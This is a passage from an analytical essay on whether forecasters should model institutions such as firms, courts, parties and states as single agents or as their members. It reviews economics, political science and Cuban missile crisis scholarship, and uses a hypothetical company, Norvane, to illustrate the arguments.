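Here aᵢ is how much a change in the weight affects purchases of good i, and bⱼ is how much a compensated change in price j affects the weight. The added terms form a matrix of rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row, because every price acts through the same weight. A household with k decision-makers has k − 1 independent weights, so the added matrix has rank at most k − 1. The test for couples needs at least five goods, because with fewer, any departure from symmetry has the predicted form.

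Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to Canadian surveys of household spending. The data for single people were consistent with symmetry, while the data for couples departed from it in a way consistent with rank one. The results for single people serve as a control, because a badly chosen demand equation would probably have made them fail too. Still, passing a test may only mean the data were too noisy to reveal a failure.

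Other studies look at changes in who receives the money. If a household has one set of preferences, a payment should have the same effect whichever partner gets it. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales studied a British reform of the late 1970s that moved child benefits from fathers to mothers. Afterwards, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, examine what researchers can learn from such changes, which alter the partners' influence but not their preferences or total budget. If two such changes affect spending only through the weight given to each partner's preferences, the ratio of their effects must be the same for every good.

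Households do not always use resources efficiently either. Christopher Udry found that households in Burkina Faso used less labour and fertiliser on plots farmed by women than on similar plots farmed by men. They could have grown more by moving some of these inputs to the women's plots. A model of two people who follow an efficient rule fails here, so a forecaster would need to know more about how husbands and wives divide resources.

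The household test counts only the weights that change. A couple whose weights never change would respond symmetrically, as one person would, so symmetric responses do not show that only one person decides. In principle, an analyst could apply a similar test to Norvane's purchases of coal, gas, electricity, labour and transport, because a company that minimises the cost of a given output also has symmetric responses. A departure from symmetry might mean that expensive coal gives the managers of gas-fired plants more influence. But the analyst would need many independent price changes, and one company's records may not contain enough.

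### Whether a group has a mind of its own

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue from the discursive dilemma that a group agent "has to develop a mind of its own" (quoted in Spiegel 2026, *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*). An agent needs reasonably consistent attitudes, and a group cannot guarantee these by adopting the majority view on each issue.

They combine this with methodological individualism, the principle that explanations of social phenomena should refer only to individuals and not to any mysterious collective force. In their view, a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, so the group's attitudes cannot change unless those contributions do. But the group's attitude on an issue need not depend on the members' attitudes on that same issue. Under a premise-based rule, for example, the judges' opinions on liability are neither necessary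 nor sufficient to determine the court's.

Thomas Hobbes explained corporate agents in terms of individuals. Pettit's chapter *Corporate Agency* describes him as holding that corporate agents are real but relate to individual agents as a fiction relates to the real thing. List and Pettit think groups that manage the discursive dilemma have more autonomy than Hobbes's account suggests.

An example from their 2002 paper shows why autonomy might matter to a forecaster. Suppose a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and in September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose also that it refuses to borrow and that its members divide as the three judges did. Most members will oppose the spending cut, so a forecaster who polls them in September will predict that the party will reject it. A forecaster who has only the party's announcements, and expects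 it to honour them, will predict that the party will approve it. If the party gives priority to its earlier commitments, the second forecaster is right, despite having less information about the members. A member model could also make the right prediction, but it would have to include the past votes and the members' willingness to be bound by them.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* sets out a test of group agency on the US Supreme Court. It compares how much weight later cases give to rationales that a majority of the justices supported and to stated premises that only a minority supported. Equal weight would imply that the Court has a mind of its own, while more weight for the majority's rationales would favour reducing that mind to the minds of the justices. A simpler explanation for equal weight, though, is that later judges may follow a convention of applying whatever an opinion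 states, without checking how many justices agreed with each part.

In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig analyses institutional positions as status roles, which are functions that people collectively accept and that someone performs partly by acting intentionally in the role. On this analysis, "Norvane denied the claim" might mean that a press officer issued a denial in a role that others accept as speaking for the company, which requires no corporate belief. This favours a predictive model with variables for roles and powers as well as for people. Such a model can give the same forecasts as one that attributes beliefs to Norvane.

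Spiegel goes further and argues that List and Pettit have not shown that group agents exist. She thinks describing a group as one agent is merely convenient, like using the simple laws of thermodynamics, which reduce to the more complicated laws of statistical mechanics. She also thinks supervenience adds nothing to the mathematics. A decision rule maps members' attitudes to an output, and if the output is inconsistent, one can relax the conditions or say that the individuals have failed to form a group. She thinks the comparison with the mind and brain does not help either, because there are independent signs that individual minds exist.

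Her argument about convenience matters less to a forecaster, who can use a variable that is merely convenient. A court that uses a premise-based rule still forms a group, and it issues a consistent verdict that a forecaster can predict.

Spiegel's objection to collective responsibility is more useful for prediction. US regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, and she points out that such a penalty can fall on employees or investors who knew nothing about the wrongdoing. A unitary-actor model would predict that the fine deters the company, while a member model's prediction would depend first on whether the people who make its privacy decisions lose anything.

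In 2013, Christian List and Kai Spiekermann proposed a compromise between individualism and holism. They accept that facts about individuals determine all social facts, but hold that some causal explanations work better at the social level. These are cases where many different arrangements of individuals could produce the same social fact, and that fact would have the same effects under any of them.

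The three judges, for example, can combine their opinions on the contract and the breach in 64 ways. The court accepts both premises in 16 of these, and under a premise-based rule it finds Norvane liable in all 16. Most judges think Norvane is liable in only 10 of those 16. A forecaster who knows the court's two findings and its rule can therefore predict the verdict with certainty, without knowing how any judge voted. The findings are variables for the court as a whole, but the forecaster can use them without attributing a goal to the court.

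## What changes when an institution's people are replaced

Changes in an institution's staff can help an analyst decide whether a world model should have variables for the members alone or also one for the institution. The three judges who heard the town's case will eventually retire, and their successors may read the same contract differently. Norvane's sales director may leave for a rival. Such a change supports the member model if the people who leave act the same way at their next institution, and supports a variable for the institution if it keeps acting the same way without them.

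Suppose Norvane's price rises average 6 per cent a year, and those of Calder, a rival, average 2 per cent. Norvane's sales director moves to Calder, whose rises then average 5 per cent. A simple model adds an effect for the company to an effect for the director:

yearly price rise = company effect + director effect

Calder's rises grew by 3 percentage points when it changed directors, so the new director's effect must be 3 points larger than her predecessor's. Under the same director, Norvane averaged 6 per cent and Calder 5, so the companies themselves differ by 1 point.

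This is correct only if nothing else changed at Calder. Its board may already have decided on higher prices and then hired someone known for charging them. A case in which nothing happens is also hard to interpret. If Norvane's prices keep rising by 6 per cent after she leaves, sales directors may have no influence there, or Norvane may have replaced her with someone who thinks as she does. A forecaster could use one variable for the company in both cases, but in the second, individual people still determine the prices.

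Neither result shows that anyone has a goal. The director might take a pricing formula from job to job out of habit. Norvane's prices might follow the same pattern because her successor inherits the same manual or the same bonus. To find a goal, the analyst still has to see how behavior responds when the consequences of an action change.

### Managers who change companies

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) applied this idea to large American companies. It used records from 1969 to 1999 to follow slightly over 500 senior managers across about 600 companies. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies. Only 117 moved from one chief executive job to another, and many of the others were finance chiefs or heads of divisions.

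For each policy, such as dividends or borrowing, Bertrand and Schoar fitted an equation of the form

yᵢₜ = αₜ + γᵢ + βXᵢₜ + λ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is company i's policy in year t, αₜ is an effect for the year, and γᵢ is an effect for the company. Xᵢₜ is the company's changing circumstances, such as its size and profits, λ is the effects of its managers, and εᵢₜ is the error. The company effect captures whatever stays the same at a company. A manager's estimated effect is therefore large mainly when two companies each depart from their own norm in the same direction while that manager is there.

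Adding the managers to the model raised its adjusted R², the share of the variation it explains corrected for the number of variables, by more than four percentage points on average. The gain was about 11 points for the number of acquisitions and 7 points for dividends, but only 2 points for debt, from 39 to 41 per cent. Some of the differences between managers were large. The average company in the sample made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile reduced this by 0.49, and one at the 75th increased it by 0.44.

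For some policies, companies and their circumstances explained far more than managers did. They accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in capital spending before the model included managers. But the comparison is biased towards companies, because the method would count a founder who ran a firm for the whole period as part of the company effect.

Bertrand and Schoar also tested whether boards had started the changes before the managers came. They repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years early. The link between a manager's record at the first company and policy at the second almost disappeared, so most of the changes came after the manager's arrival. They concede that a board might still have waited for the new manager before carrying out its own plan. Because companies do not choose managers at random, Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured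 managers' causal effect.

### Departures the company did not choose

A board does not choose when death or serious illness removes a chief executive. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) compared such exogenous departures, which the company did not decide on, with endogenous ones, such as dismissals. An earlier draft covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and in some analyses also counted natural retirements as exogenous, according to the team's summary, which Small (2011) posted in *Managers Who Lack Style*.

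Average changes are a poor test here because if one successor borrows more than the previous chief executive and another borrows less, the average change can be zero even though both matter. Fee and colleagues therefore tested whether policies became unusually variable, and found that they did not after exogenous departures. The earlier draft also found no significant abnormal changes in asset growth, investment, debt or profitability.

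After endogenous departures, policies did change by abnormally large amounts, and the changes were larger where the company could probably choose from more candidates. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that styles have real effects and that boards anticipate those effects when they hire. At Calder, this would mean that the new director did cause the higher prices and that the board hired her to raise them. A model that included only the director's effect would miss the board's decision. One could represent that decision as the votes of individual board members or as a goal of the company, but we can't tell from these data which is better.

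The team also disputes the central claim of *Managing with Style*, because their evidence suggests that managers do not take their styles from one employer to another. They think the standard statistical tests of manager effects are inappropriate. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, found more reason to doubt those tests. They tried to replicate the 2003 results and generally found weaker effects. They then randomly assigned managers to companies where those managers had never worked, and the results were generally as strong as those from the managers' real careers.

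This could happen if company policies drift. Suppose Norvane's debt over six years is 30, 31, 33, 34, 36 and 37 per cent of its assets. It averages 31.3 per cent in the first three years and 35.7 per cent in the last three. A variable for any manager listed as arriving in the fourth year will seem to explain a rise of about 4.3 points, even if that manager was working elsewhere. The correction in adjusted R² does not solve this, because it treats the errors in neighbouring years as unrelated.

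### When a chief executive dies suddenly

The case that chief executives are interchangeable is weaker when judged by company value. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) collected 449 cases in which the chief executive of a listed American company died in office between 1980 and 2012, compared with 109 in the study by Fee and colleagues. They treated 152 of the deaths as sudden, meaning that there were no earlier reports of poor health.

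When a chief executive died suddenly, the company's share price fell by about 1 per cent on average relative to the market over the four trading days around the news, a drop that was not statistically significant. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13 per cent, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent in each direction over an ordinary period of the same length. Investors evidently thought that some companies had lost a good chief executive and that others would be better off with the successor.

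Later events suggest that the investors were well informed. Over three years, the failure rate among companies with the worst third of share price reactions was 8.5 percentage points higher than among similar companies, while the rate for the best third was 5.7 points lower. Average profitability hardly changed after sudden deaths, consistent with the smaller study, but the changes varied unusually widely between companies.

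Jenter and colleagues found no unusual dispersion in operating performance after deaths that followed an illness. Fee and colleagues combined these deaths with sudden ones, which may explain part of the disagreement. A company with months to prepare can arrange a smoother succession, but the illness may also have affected performance before the death, which makes the comparison difficult.

The positive reactions are hard to explain with a simple unitary-actor model. If a company always employed whoever was best for its shareholders, net of pay, losing that person should never increase its value. Yet share prices rose by about 4 per cent on average when a chief executive over 65 died suddenly, and by about 7 per cent when an old founder did. Jenter and colleagues suggest that some long-serving chief executives and founders are hard to remove. A member model can represent this by giving the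 founder enough power over the board to stay.

However, age and power are of limited use in forecasting, because all the characteristics of chief executives and companies in the study together explain only a small part of the variation in share price reactions. Even if a member model is correct to include the person, it may lack the information needed to predict that person's effect.

### How much of a company's profit depends on its chief executive

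An older line of research has estimated how much of the variation in profits is associated with which chief executive is in charge, after removing the effects of the year, the industry and the company. Estimates of this "CEO effect" are most often near 15 per cent, according to *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017).

Luck alone can produce such a figure. Suppose that yearly profits are pure noise and every chief executive serves five years. Some chief executives will seem better than others because their five-year averages will differ by chance. These differences will account for about a fifth of the variation in yearly profits, unless the method corrects for chance.

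Markus Fitza tested the problem with simulated companies whose performance depended entirely on chance. Carrier Management (2015), a trade magazine for insurers, reported his conclusion that chance could account for over 70 per cent of the CEO effect found in earlier studies. If chance accounted for 70 per cent of an estimated CEO effect of 15 per cent, about 4.5 per cent would be left for the chief executives. Quigley and Graffin replied that his method substantially overstates the role of chance and that better statistical models give a larger CEO effect. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that his conclusion still holds with those models under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies.

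The dispute is partly about how luck persists. A company that wins a ten-year contract by luck may do well for one chief executive's entire term, and a simulation that draws luck anew each year would leave this out. Quigley and Graffin also acknowledge that the whole literature relies on association. For prediction, a more useful test would be whether adding the chief executive's name improves forecasts of profits the analyst has not yet seen. A variable that only captures past luck would not improve those forecasts, even if it explained past profits well.

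### One price in every store

Retail chains allow a different comparison, because one institution has many sets of local people at once. Each store has its own manager, customers and competitors. If these determined a store's prices, stores in the same chain should often charge different amounts for the same goods.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly uniform prices across their stores. They also estimated that customers' sensitivity to price differs substantially between stores in the same chain. A chain maximizing profit at each store would charge more where customers were less sensitive.

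In a standard model, the most profitable price is

price = cost × e / (e − 1)

where e is the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. For an item that costs the chain $1, the best price is $2 at a store where e is 2 and $1.50 at a store where e is 3. If the chain charges $1.75 at both, it loses some profit at each.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain earns $16 million less profit a year than it would at optimal prices. The estimated loss depends on the method. NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018), a summary of an earlier draft, put it at 7 to 9 per cent of profits.

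A variable for the chain helps predict prices. Someone who knows what a chain charges for cereal in one town can predict what it charges in another without knowing anything about the people who work or shop there. They can also predict that a factory closure in one town will not reduce prices much at the local branch. A unitary-actor model that assumed the chain maximizes profit would get both predictions wrong.

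Yet differences in average prices between chains are broadly consistent with the optimal benchmark. This fits a mixed explanation in which a chain chooses its general price level to suit its customers as a whole, then applies it everywhere as a routine. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest managerial inertia as one likely reason for the uniform pricing.

The chain may also be pursuing profit but facing costs that the benchmark leaves out. Setting separate prices takes staff and data, and the NBER summary suggests that chains may accept lower profits to reduce this overhead. If local pricing would cost the median chain more than $16 million a year to run, uniform pricing is more profitable. An analyst could test this explanation when cheaper software reduces that cost. A chain that had avoided local pricing because of the expense should start to vary its prices, while one that followed a habit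 would probably keep them uniform, at least for some years.

The analyst also can't learn about the people at head office by comparing stores. One pricing director could be responsible for every price in the chain. To find out, the analyst would need to see what happened when that director left.

### Legislators who change party

When a legislator changes party mid-career, the person stays the same and the institution changes. The legislator's votes should move towards those of the new party if parties influence their members, and should not change if parties are only groups of people who already agree.

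*Out of Step, Out of Party* (Shor 2026) collects 528 cases of legislators switching party in 49 American states between 1974 and 2024. For 401 of them, it has scores from before and after the switch that use recorded votes to place the legislator on a scale from liberal to conservative. Legislators who switched between the two major parties moved by 0.60 on average, about two-fifths of the typical gap of 1.5 between the parties' middle members. Of those who switched, 94 per cent of Democrats who became Republicans and 97 per cent of Republicans who became Democrats moved toward their new party.

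Legislators who switched parties did not become typical members of their new parties. The typical Democrat who became a Republican was more conservative than about 91 per cent of Democratic colleagues before switching, but less conservative than about 78 per cent of Republicans afterwards. A forecaster would therefore do best to use both the party and the legislator's own record, as in a hierarchical model.

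Legislators choose to switch parties, so the new party may not have caused the change in their votes. Someone who has gradually become more conservative may join the Republicans for that reason, and would have voted more conservatively even without joining. Shor gives each legislator only one score before the switch and one after, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the legislator was already shifting beforehand.

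A comparison group helps with part of this problem. *The Dynamics of Congressional Behavior*, a study of the US Congress from 1947 to 1997, compares members who switched parties with similar members who stayed in theirs. The switchers' voting changed significantly when they switched, while the others' did not. Even so, two members can have similar voting records when only one has privately changed her mind.

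Shor finds more evidence of party influence in how the size of the shift varies. The shift is larger where the two parties are internally united and far apart, conditions that give party leaders more power. It is also about 0.8 for Democrats who had been close to the middle of their party, but only about 0.3 for the most conservative Democrats. He takes this difference as a sign that leaders put the most pressure on members they can persuade.

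Both patterns could also come from selection. A very conservative Democrat could become a Republican with hardly any change of mind, while one in the middle of the party has little reason to switch without a large change. When the parties are far apart, only people whose opinions have changed a lot may be willing to switch. Shor notes that switching then requires a larger ideological leap, and finds that fewer legislators do it.

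The influence of a party label may also change over time. Nokken and Poole (2004), in *Congressional Party Defection in American History*, found that party switchers' voting patterns differed substantially across three periods of the American two-party system. A model trained on one period could misjudge how far a switcher would move in another.

If parties do cause part of the shift, a model of legislators needs a variable for the party. But the model doesn't have to give the party its own goals. Leaders can reward loyal members with committee seats and campaign money, and a model of individual members can include these rewards and the leaders' reasons for offering them.

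### Predicting the votes of Supreme Court justices

The US Supreme Court has kept the same basic function for over two centuries, though all its members have been replaced many times. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) describes two traditions of modelling the Court, one based on estimating the justices' ideologies from their votes and the other on predicting outcomes from structured data about each case.

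The best-known work in the second tradition is by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017). Their program predicts each justice's vote from information available before the decision, including who the justices are, and then counts the predicted votes to predict the outcome. Across nearly two centuries of decisions, it correctly predicted 71.9 per cent of about 240,000 votes and 70.2 per cent of about 28,000 case outcomes.

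These figures need a baseline, because in modern times the Court has reversed the lower court more often than not. The researchers compared their program with a rule that always predicts whichever result has been more common in recent terms, using the number of terms that made the rule most accurate. Over the past century, the program did better by nearly 5 per cent. So a member model with a decision rule predicted slightly better than a simple summary of the Court's habits. Some of that advantage must come from the details of the cases, because the baseline ignores those as well as the justices.

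The program predicted 71.9 per cent of the justices' votes correctly. If its errors for the nine justices were independent, it would have predicted the majority correctly in roughly 92 per cent of cases. It did so in only 70.2 per cent, so its errors about different justices must tend to occur in the same cases.

Some factor that the program does not capture therefore affects many justices at once. Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo, whose earlier work *DRAssist* (2025) describes, used this to predict one justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and all nine justices' votes in earlier cases. Their predictions were right 83 per cent of the time, without any information about the content of the cases. The method cannot forecast a case, because the Court announces all nine votes together, but its accuracy confirms that colleagues' votes contain a great deal of information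 about a justice's vote. The shared factor could be the strength of one side's argument, which would persuade judges on any court, so it need not be a variable for the Supreme Court in particular.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) applies language models to the same problem. It builds a profile of each justice from 14 tendencies in that justice's earlier opinions. It also includes a version of the task without the profile, which makes it possible to measure the profile's effect.

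Even when justices differ greatly, replacing one of them may not affect the Court's decisions. Suppose the nine justices can be ordered politically from left to right, and the majority follows the fifth. If the justice furthest to the left retires and the successor is also to the left of the fifth, the fifth is still in the middle and every verdict stays the same. If the fifth retires, the Court's position can change in many cases at once. An analyst who observed only the first retirement might conclude that the Court's position doesn't depend on who sits on it.

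### National leaders who die in office

Economic growth often changes when a country gets a new leader, but the change in growth may have caused the change of leader. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* mentions evidence that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. Comparing growth before and after every change of leader would therefore mix the leader's effect on the economy with the economy's effect on who leads.

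In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths appears to be unrelated to economic conditions. As with chief executives, the test has to be whether growth changes by more than usual around the deaths, in either direction.

They found robust evidence that it does. The effects appear strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints on their power. A member model with a decision rule would predict this. A new leader who can decide economic policy alone can change it completely, but where a leader needs the agreement of a legislature and a cabinet, the leader's death changes only one of the people whose views matter.

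A weaker effect in democracies does not prove that a democratic state has stable goals of its own. When an American president dies, for example, the vice-president takes over, and the two have usually run on the same programme. Their similarity could keep policy stable even if the president's personal views determined it.

A forecaster who accepts that leaders matter may still be unable to tell which ones are good for growth. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions and found that few were statistically significant. *Leader Value Added* interprets the 2005 results as implying that leaders' contributions have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points of growth. If successive leaders' contributions are independent, the difference between a leader and the successor has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points.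 A difference of that size is large for an economy but hard to detect in any one case.

To see why, suppose that a country's growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 points for reasons unrelated to its leader. Over a ten-year rule, chance will still move average growth by about 5/√10, or 1.6 points, which is slightly more than leaders themselves typically contribute. If growth under one leader was 2 points above what the country would otherwise expect, the best estimate of that leader's contribution is

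2 × 1.5² / (1.5² + 5²/10) ≈ 0.9 points

More than half of the apparent success is probably luck. A world model should therefore include a variable for the leader of an autocracy, but its estimate of that variable should remain quite uncertain, even after ten years of data.

Economic growth is also only an indirect measure of what a state does. A new leader might change a country's alliances without affecting its economy, or might keep the same policies while a disastrous harvest reduces growth.

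### What each type of institution favours

None of these studies directly compares all three explanations. The retail study comes closest to testing the unitary actor explanation, since it calculates what a profit-seeking chain would charge. In most of the other studies, evidence that a person matters supports the member model, but a finding of no change does not settle which explanation is right.

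| Institution | Design | Finding | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Managers who move between companies | Managers seem to explain some policies, but randomly reassigned managers do about as well | Member model, very weakly |
| Companies | Chief executives who die or fall ill | No unusual variability in policies overall, but large gains and losses in value after sudden deaths | Member model for company value; undecided for policies |
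| Retail chains | Stores with different local conditions and one owner | Nearly uniform prices, at a cost of about $16 million a year for the median chain | Routine model for the uniformity; unitary-actor model for the average price level |
| Parties | Legislators who switch | Votes move by about two-fifths of the gap between the parties | Member model that includes the party's influence |
| US Supreme Court | Predicting each justice's vote and counting the votes | 70.2 per cent of outcomes correct, modestly better than a rule based on recent results | Member model with majority rule, by a small margin |
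| States | Leaders who die from natural causes or accidents | Growth changes by more than usual, most clearly in autocracies | Member model in autocracies; undecided in democracies |

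## States and movements in news and historical records

The best-known comparison of the three explanations concerns the United States and the Soviet Union. In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) argued that most analysts explain such events as the purposeful acts of unified governments, often without noticing that they are using a model.

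Graham Allison gave the name Rational Policy Model to the habit of treating a state as a single actor, and he proposed two alternatives. In the Organizational Process Model, a government's acts are the output of large organisations following standard procedures. In the Bureaucratic Politics Model, they result from bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power.

Allison compared the analyst to someone watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The viewer would naturally assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, the viewer might instead suspect that a few organisations are taking turns, each moving its own pieces according to a fixed plan, or that several players with different objectives are bargaining over every move.

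### Missile sites in plain view

Soviet troops carefully hid the missiles on their way to Cuba, but the launch sites were easy to recognise from the air. A unitary-actor model has to explain both facts with a single goal. Moscow may have cared more about speed than secrecy once the missiles had landed. Or it may have wanted the Americans to find them, though it would then have had little reason to hide the shipments.

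Allison's 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, uses organisational routines to explain the contrast between how the missiles were moved and how the sites were built. The crews who built the sites had built similar ones in the Soviet Union, where nobody camouflaged them, and they left the Cuban sites uncamouflaged too. Other organisations, with different habits, had moved the missiles. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, find this explanation interesting but point out that the standard layout may also have had sound engineering reasons.

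A member model distinguishes the people who expected the plan to work from those who did not. The CIA's history of the Soviet deception reports that the top officials disagreed about whether it would work. Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy prime minister, was sceptical and warned that palm trees would give poor cover, according to HistoryNet's review of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy.

In *Blundering on the Brink*, Radchenko and Zubok (2023) use Soviet records to describe how Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, an artilleryman who knew little about missiles, visited Cuba and told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide them. In July 1962, the commander of the missile division, Igor Statsenko, flew over the proposed sites and saw that they would not, because the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. He and other officers told their superiors, but the news apparently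 never reached Khrushchev.

Statsenko's own account, the *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962), strongly suggests that the troops cared about concealment. They unloaded missiles only at night, in blacked-out ports. On the road they wore Cuban uniforms, gave no orders in Russian, sent decoy columns ahead and staged fake traffic accidents. Survey teams inspected 151 areas on foot to find ten launch sites. But the Cuban government wanted no site larger than 500 hectares, which crowded the equipment together. Rain and humidity ruled out the usual dug shelters, so the men lived in tent cities, which Statsenko called one of the main signs that revealed the deployment.

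Routines still explain part of the failure. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, General Yesin, who took part as a young officer, blames the secrecy of the planning. Only a few General Staff officers were involved, none of them missile specialists, so nobody adapted the standard concealment procedures to the Cuban landscape. The Wilson Center, which has published translations of many of the documents, notes that the troops began requesting equipment suited to the tropics in the spring, but Moscow did nothing about the requests until August.

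The records count most against a model that gives the Soviet Union a single set of beliefs. In August 1962, the Soviet commander in Cuba knew the trees were too sparse to hide the missiles, but Khrushchev, who could cancel the operation, apparently did not. A forecaster who pooled what the two men knew, as the court pooled employees' knowledge in the Bank of New England case, would have predicted a different operation. Predicting the actual one required knowing what Khrushchev believed and that bad news reached him slowly.

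Routines also affected when the Americans found out about the missiles. After a U-2 spy plane was lost over China on 9 September, officials kept the planes away from western Cuba because they feared an outcry that would end all such flights. An agent saw the rear of a missile on 12 September, but his report took nine days to reach Washington. It arrived two days after the intelligence chiefs met and concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Allison argues that the organisations involved were working as well that month as in any other.

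Khrushchev's motives are less clear than the mistakes. He explained them to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October 1962, two days after agreeing to withdraw, and the CWIHP Bulletin, the journal of the Cold War International History Project, later printed the explanation. The record is valuable, but it shows what Khrushchev told an ally just after retreating. Allison concluded in 1971 that the main goal was to improve the nuclear balance. Radchenko and Zubok emphasise Khrushchev's resentment of American assertiveness in Europe and his fear that Kennedy would invade Cuba. Both accounts posit goals, but in the newer one the goals are mostly Khrushchev's own.

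### Whether the unitary actor got a fair test

Bendor and Hammond think many readers of *Essence of Decision* were wrong to conclude that the Cuban missile crisis had refuted the unitary-actor model, because Allison's version of the model was too weak to do well. In it, he looked for one overriding Soviet goal, although rational choice theory allows an actor to have several. He also treated the decision as a single moment, left out uncertainty and, most seriously, hardly considered what the other side would do.

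They illustrate the last point with a game in which the United States chooses how closely to inspect Cuba and the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. The American payoffs in the table are only illustrative.

| | Missiles installed | No missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if inspection is casual. No pair of fixed choices is stable, since one side always regrets its choice once it learns the other's. The game has an equilibrium only if both sides choose at random with the right probabilities. If p is the probability that the Soviet Union installs missiles, the United States is willing to randomise only when both kinds of inspection are equally good:

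p − (1 − p) = −p + 2(1 − p), so p = 0.6

An observer would therefore be unsure what was going to happen even if both states were perfectly rational. The value of p also depends on the American payoffs, not the Soviet ones, so an analyst could not calculate it just by knowing exactly how much Moscow wanted missiles in Cuba. One surprising move is weak evidence against a unitary-actor model of this kind.

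Bendor and Hammond's criticism of the routine model is that simple rules need not produce simple behaviour. Allison thought that the best prediction of what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Suppose, however, that an agency sets a quantity x each year by the rule

next x = 3.7 × x × (1 − x)

Starting from 0.4, the agency gets 0.888, then 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913. An outsider would probably call this sequence random, although the agency is following one short rule exactly. A rule can also respond to other people. An agent that follows the rule "cooperate first, then copy your partner's last move" looks peaceful with one partner and vindictive with another. The threshold-following planner at Norvane was another example.

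Organisations can also do better than their parts. The US Navy had several teams work independently on a crucial component of the Polaris missile. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams that each have a 50 per cent chance, this is 87.5 per cent. Knowing that each office has a poor record is therefore not enough to predict that the government will have one.

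Allison's bargaining model has the opposite fault to his rational one. It includes so many variables, down to officials' personalities and old debts, that Bendor and Hammond cannot find anything it excludes. The marginal likelihood penalises a model this flexible. Bendor and Hammond also see little bargaining in Kennedy's committee of advisers, the ExCom. The advisers argued, but Kennedy made the decision, and there is no evidence that he preferred another option to the blockade. The defence secretary was relatively dovish at first while many of his generals were hawkish, which fits poorly with Allison's proposition that an official's stand depends on his post.

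Two advisers can both want to avoid war and remove the missiles, yet disagree bitterly about whether an air strike would do it. A model of the ExCom's individual members could therefore give them all the same goal but different beliefs. It would predict that new evidence changes members' minds, whereas a model with conflicting goals would predict that members make deals.

Allison revised the book with Philip Zelikow in 1999, after many of the archives had opened. Bernstein, reviewing that edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, complains that it does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved.

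### Countries as rows and columns

Historians had decades and thousands of documents to work out what happened inside one government. Statisticians who study all governments at once usually cannot observe their internal workings, so they treat each country as a unit and ask what hidden quantities would explain its record.

Brendan O'Connor, Brandon Stewart and Noah Smith did this with raw news text in *Learning to Extract International Relations from Political Context* (2013). From 6.5 million news articles, they extracted phrases in which one country did something to another, such as "accuse" or "meet with". Their model has no list of event types in advance. It assumes that each phrase comes from one of K hidden types, and that each ordered pair of countries has its own mix of types in each week:

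P(phrase | source, target, week) = Σₖ P(type k | source, target, week) × P(phrase | type k)

Phrases that tend to occur between the same countries at the same time end up in the same type. In one version, each country pair's weekly mix of types starts from its mix the week before, so a pair with little news in a given week keeps roughly the same relationship.

The team checked the types against experts' ratings of how hostile different verbs are. They also tested whether the weekly mixes could detect military disputes in progress between pairs of countries, as recorded in a separate historical dataset, but not whether they could forecast them. A regression that used the phrases directly, without any hidden types, scored 0.62 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. It beat every version of the model that ignored the previous week. The version that used the previous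 week beat the regression when it had 100 types, so latent relations helped, but only when the model allowed them to persist from one week to the next.

Schein, Paisley and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Poisson Tensor Factorization for Inferring Multilateral Relations from Sparse Dyadic Event Counts*, start from coded events instead of text. They arrange the counts in a four-way table by sender, receiver, type of action and date. The expected count in each cell is a sum over hidden components:

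expected count = Σₖ senderₖ × receiverₖ × actionₖ × dateₖ

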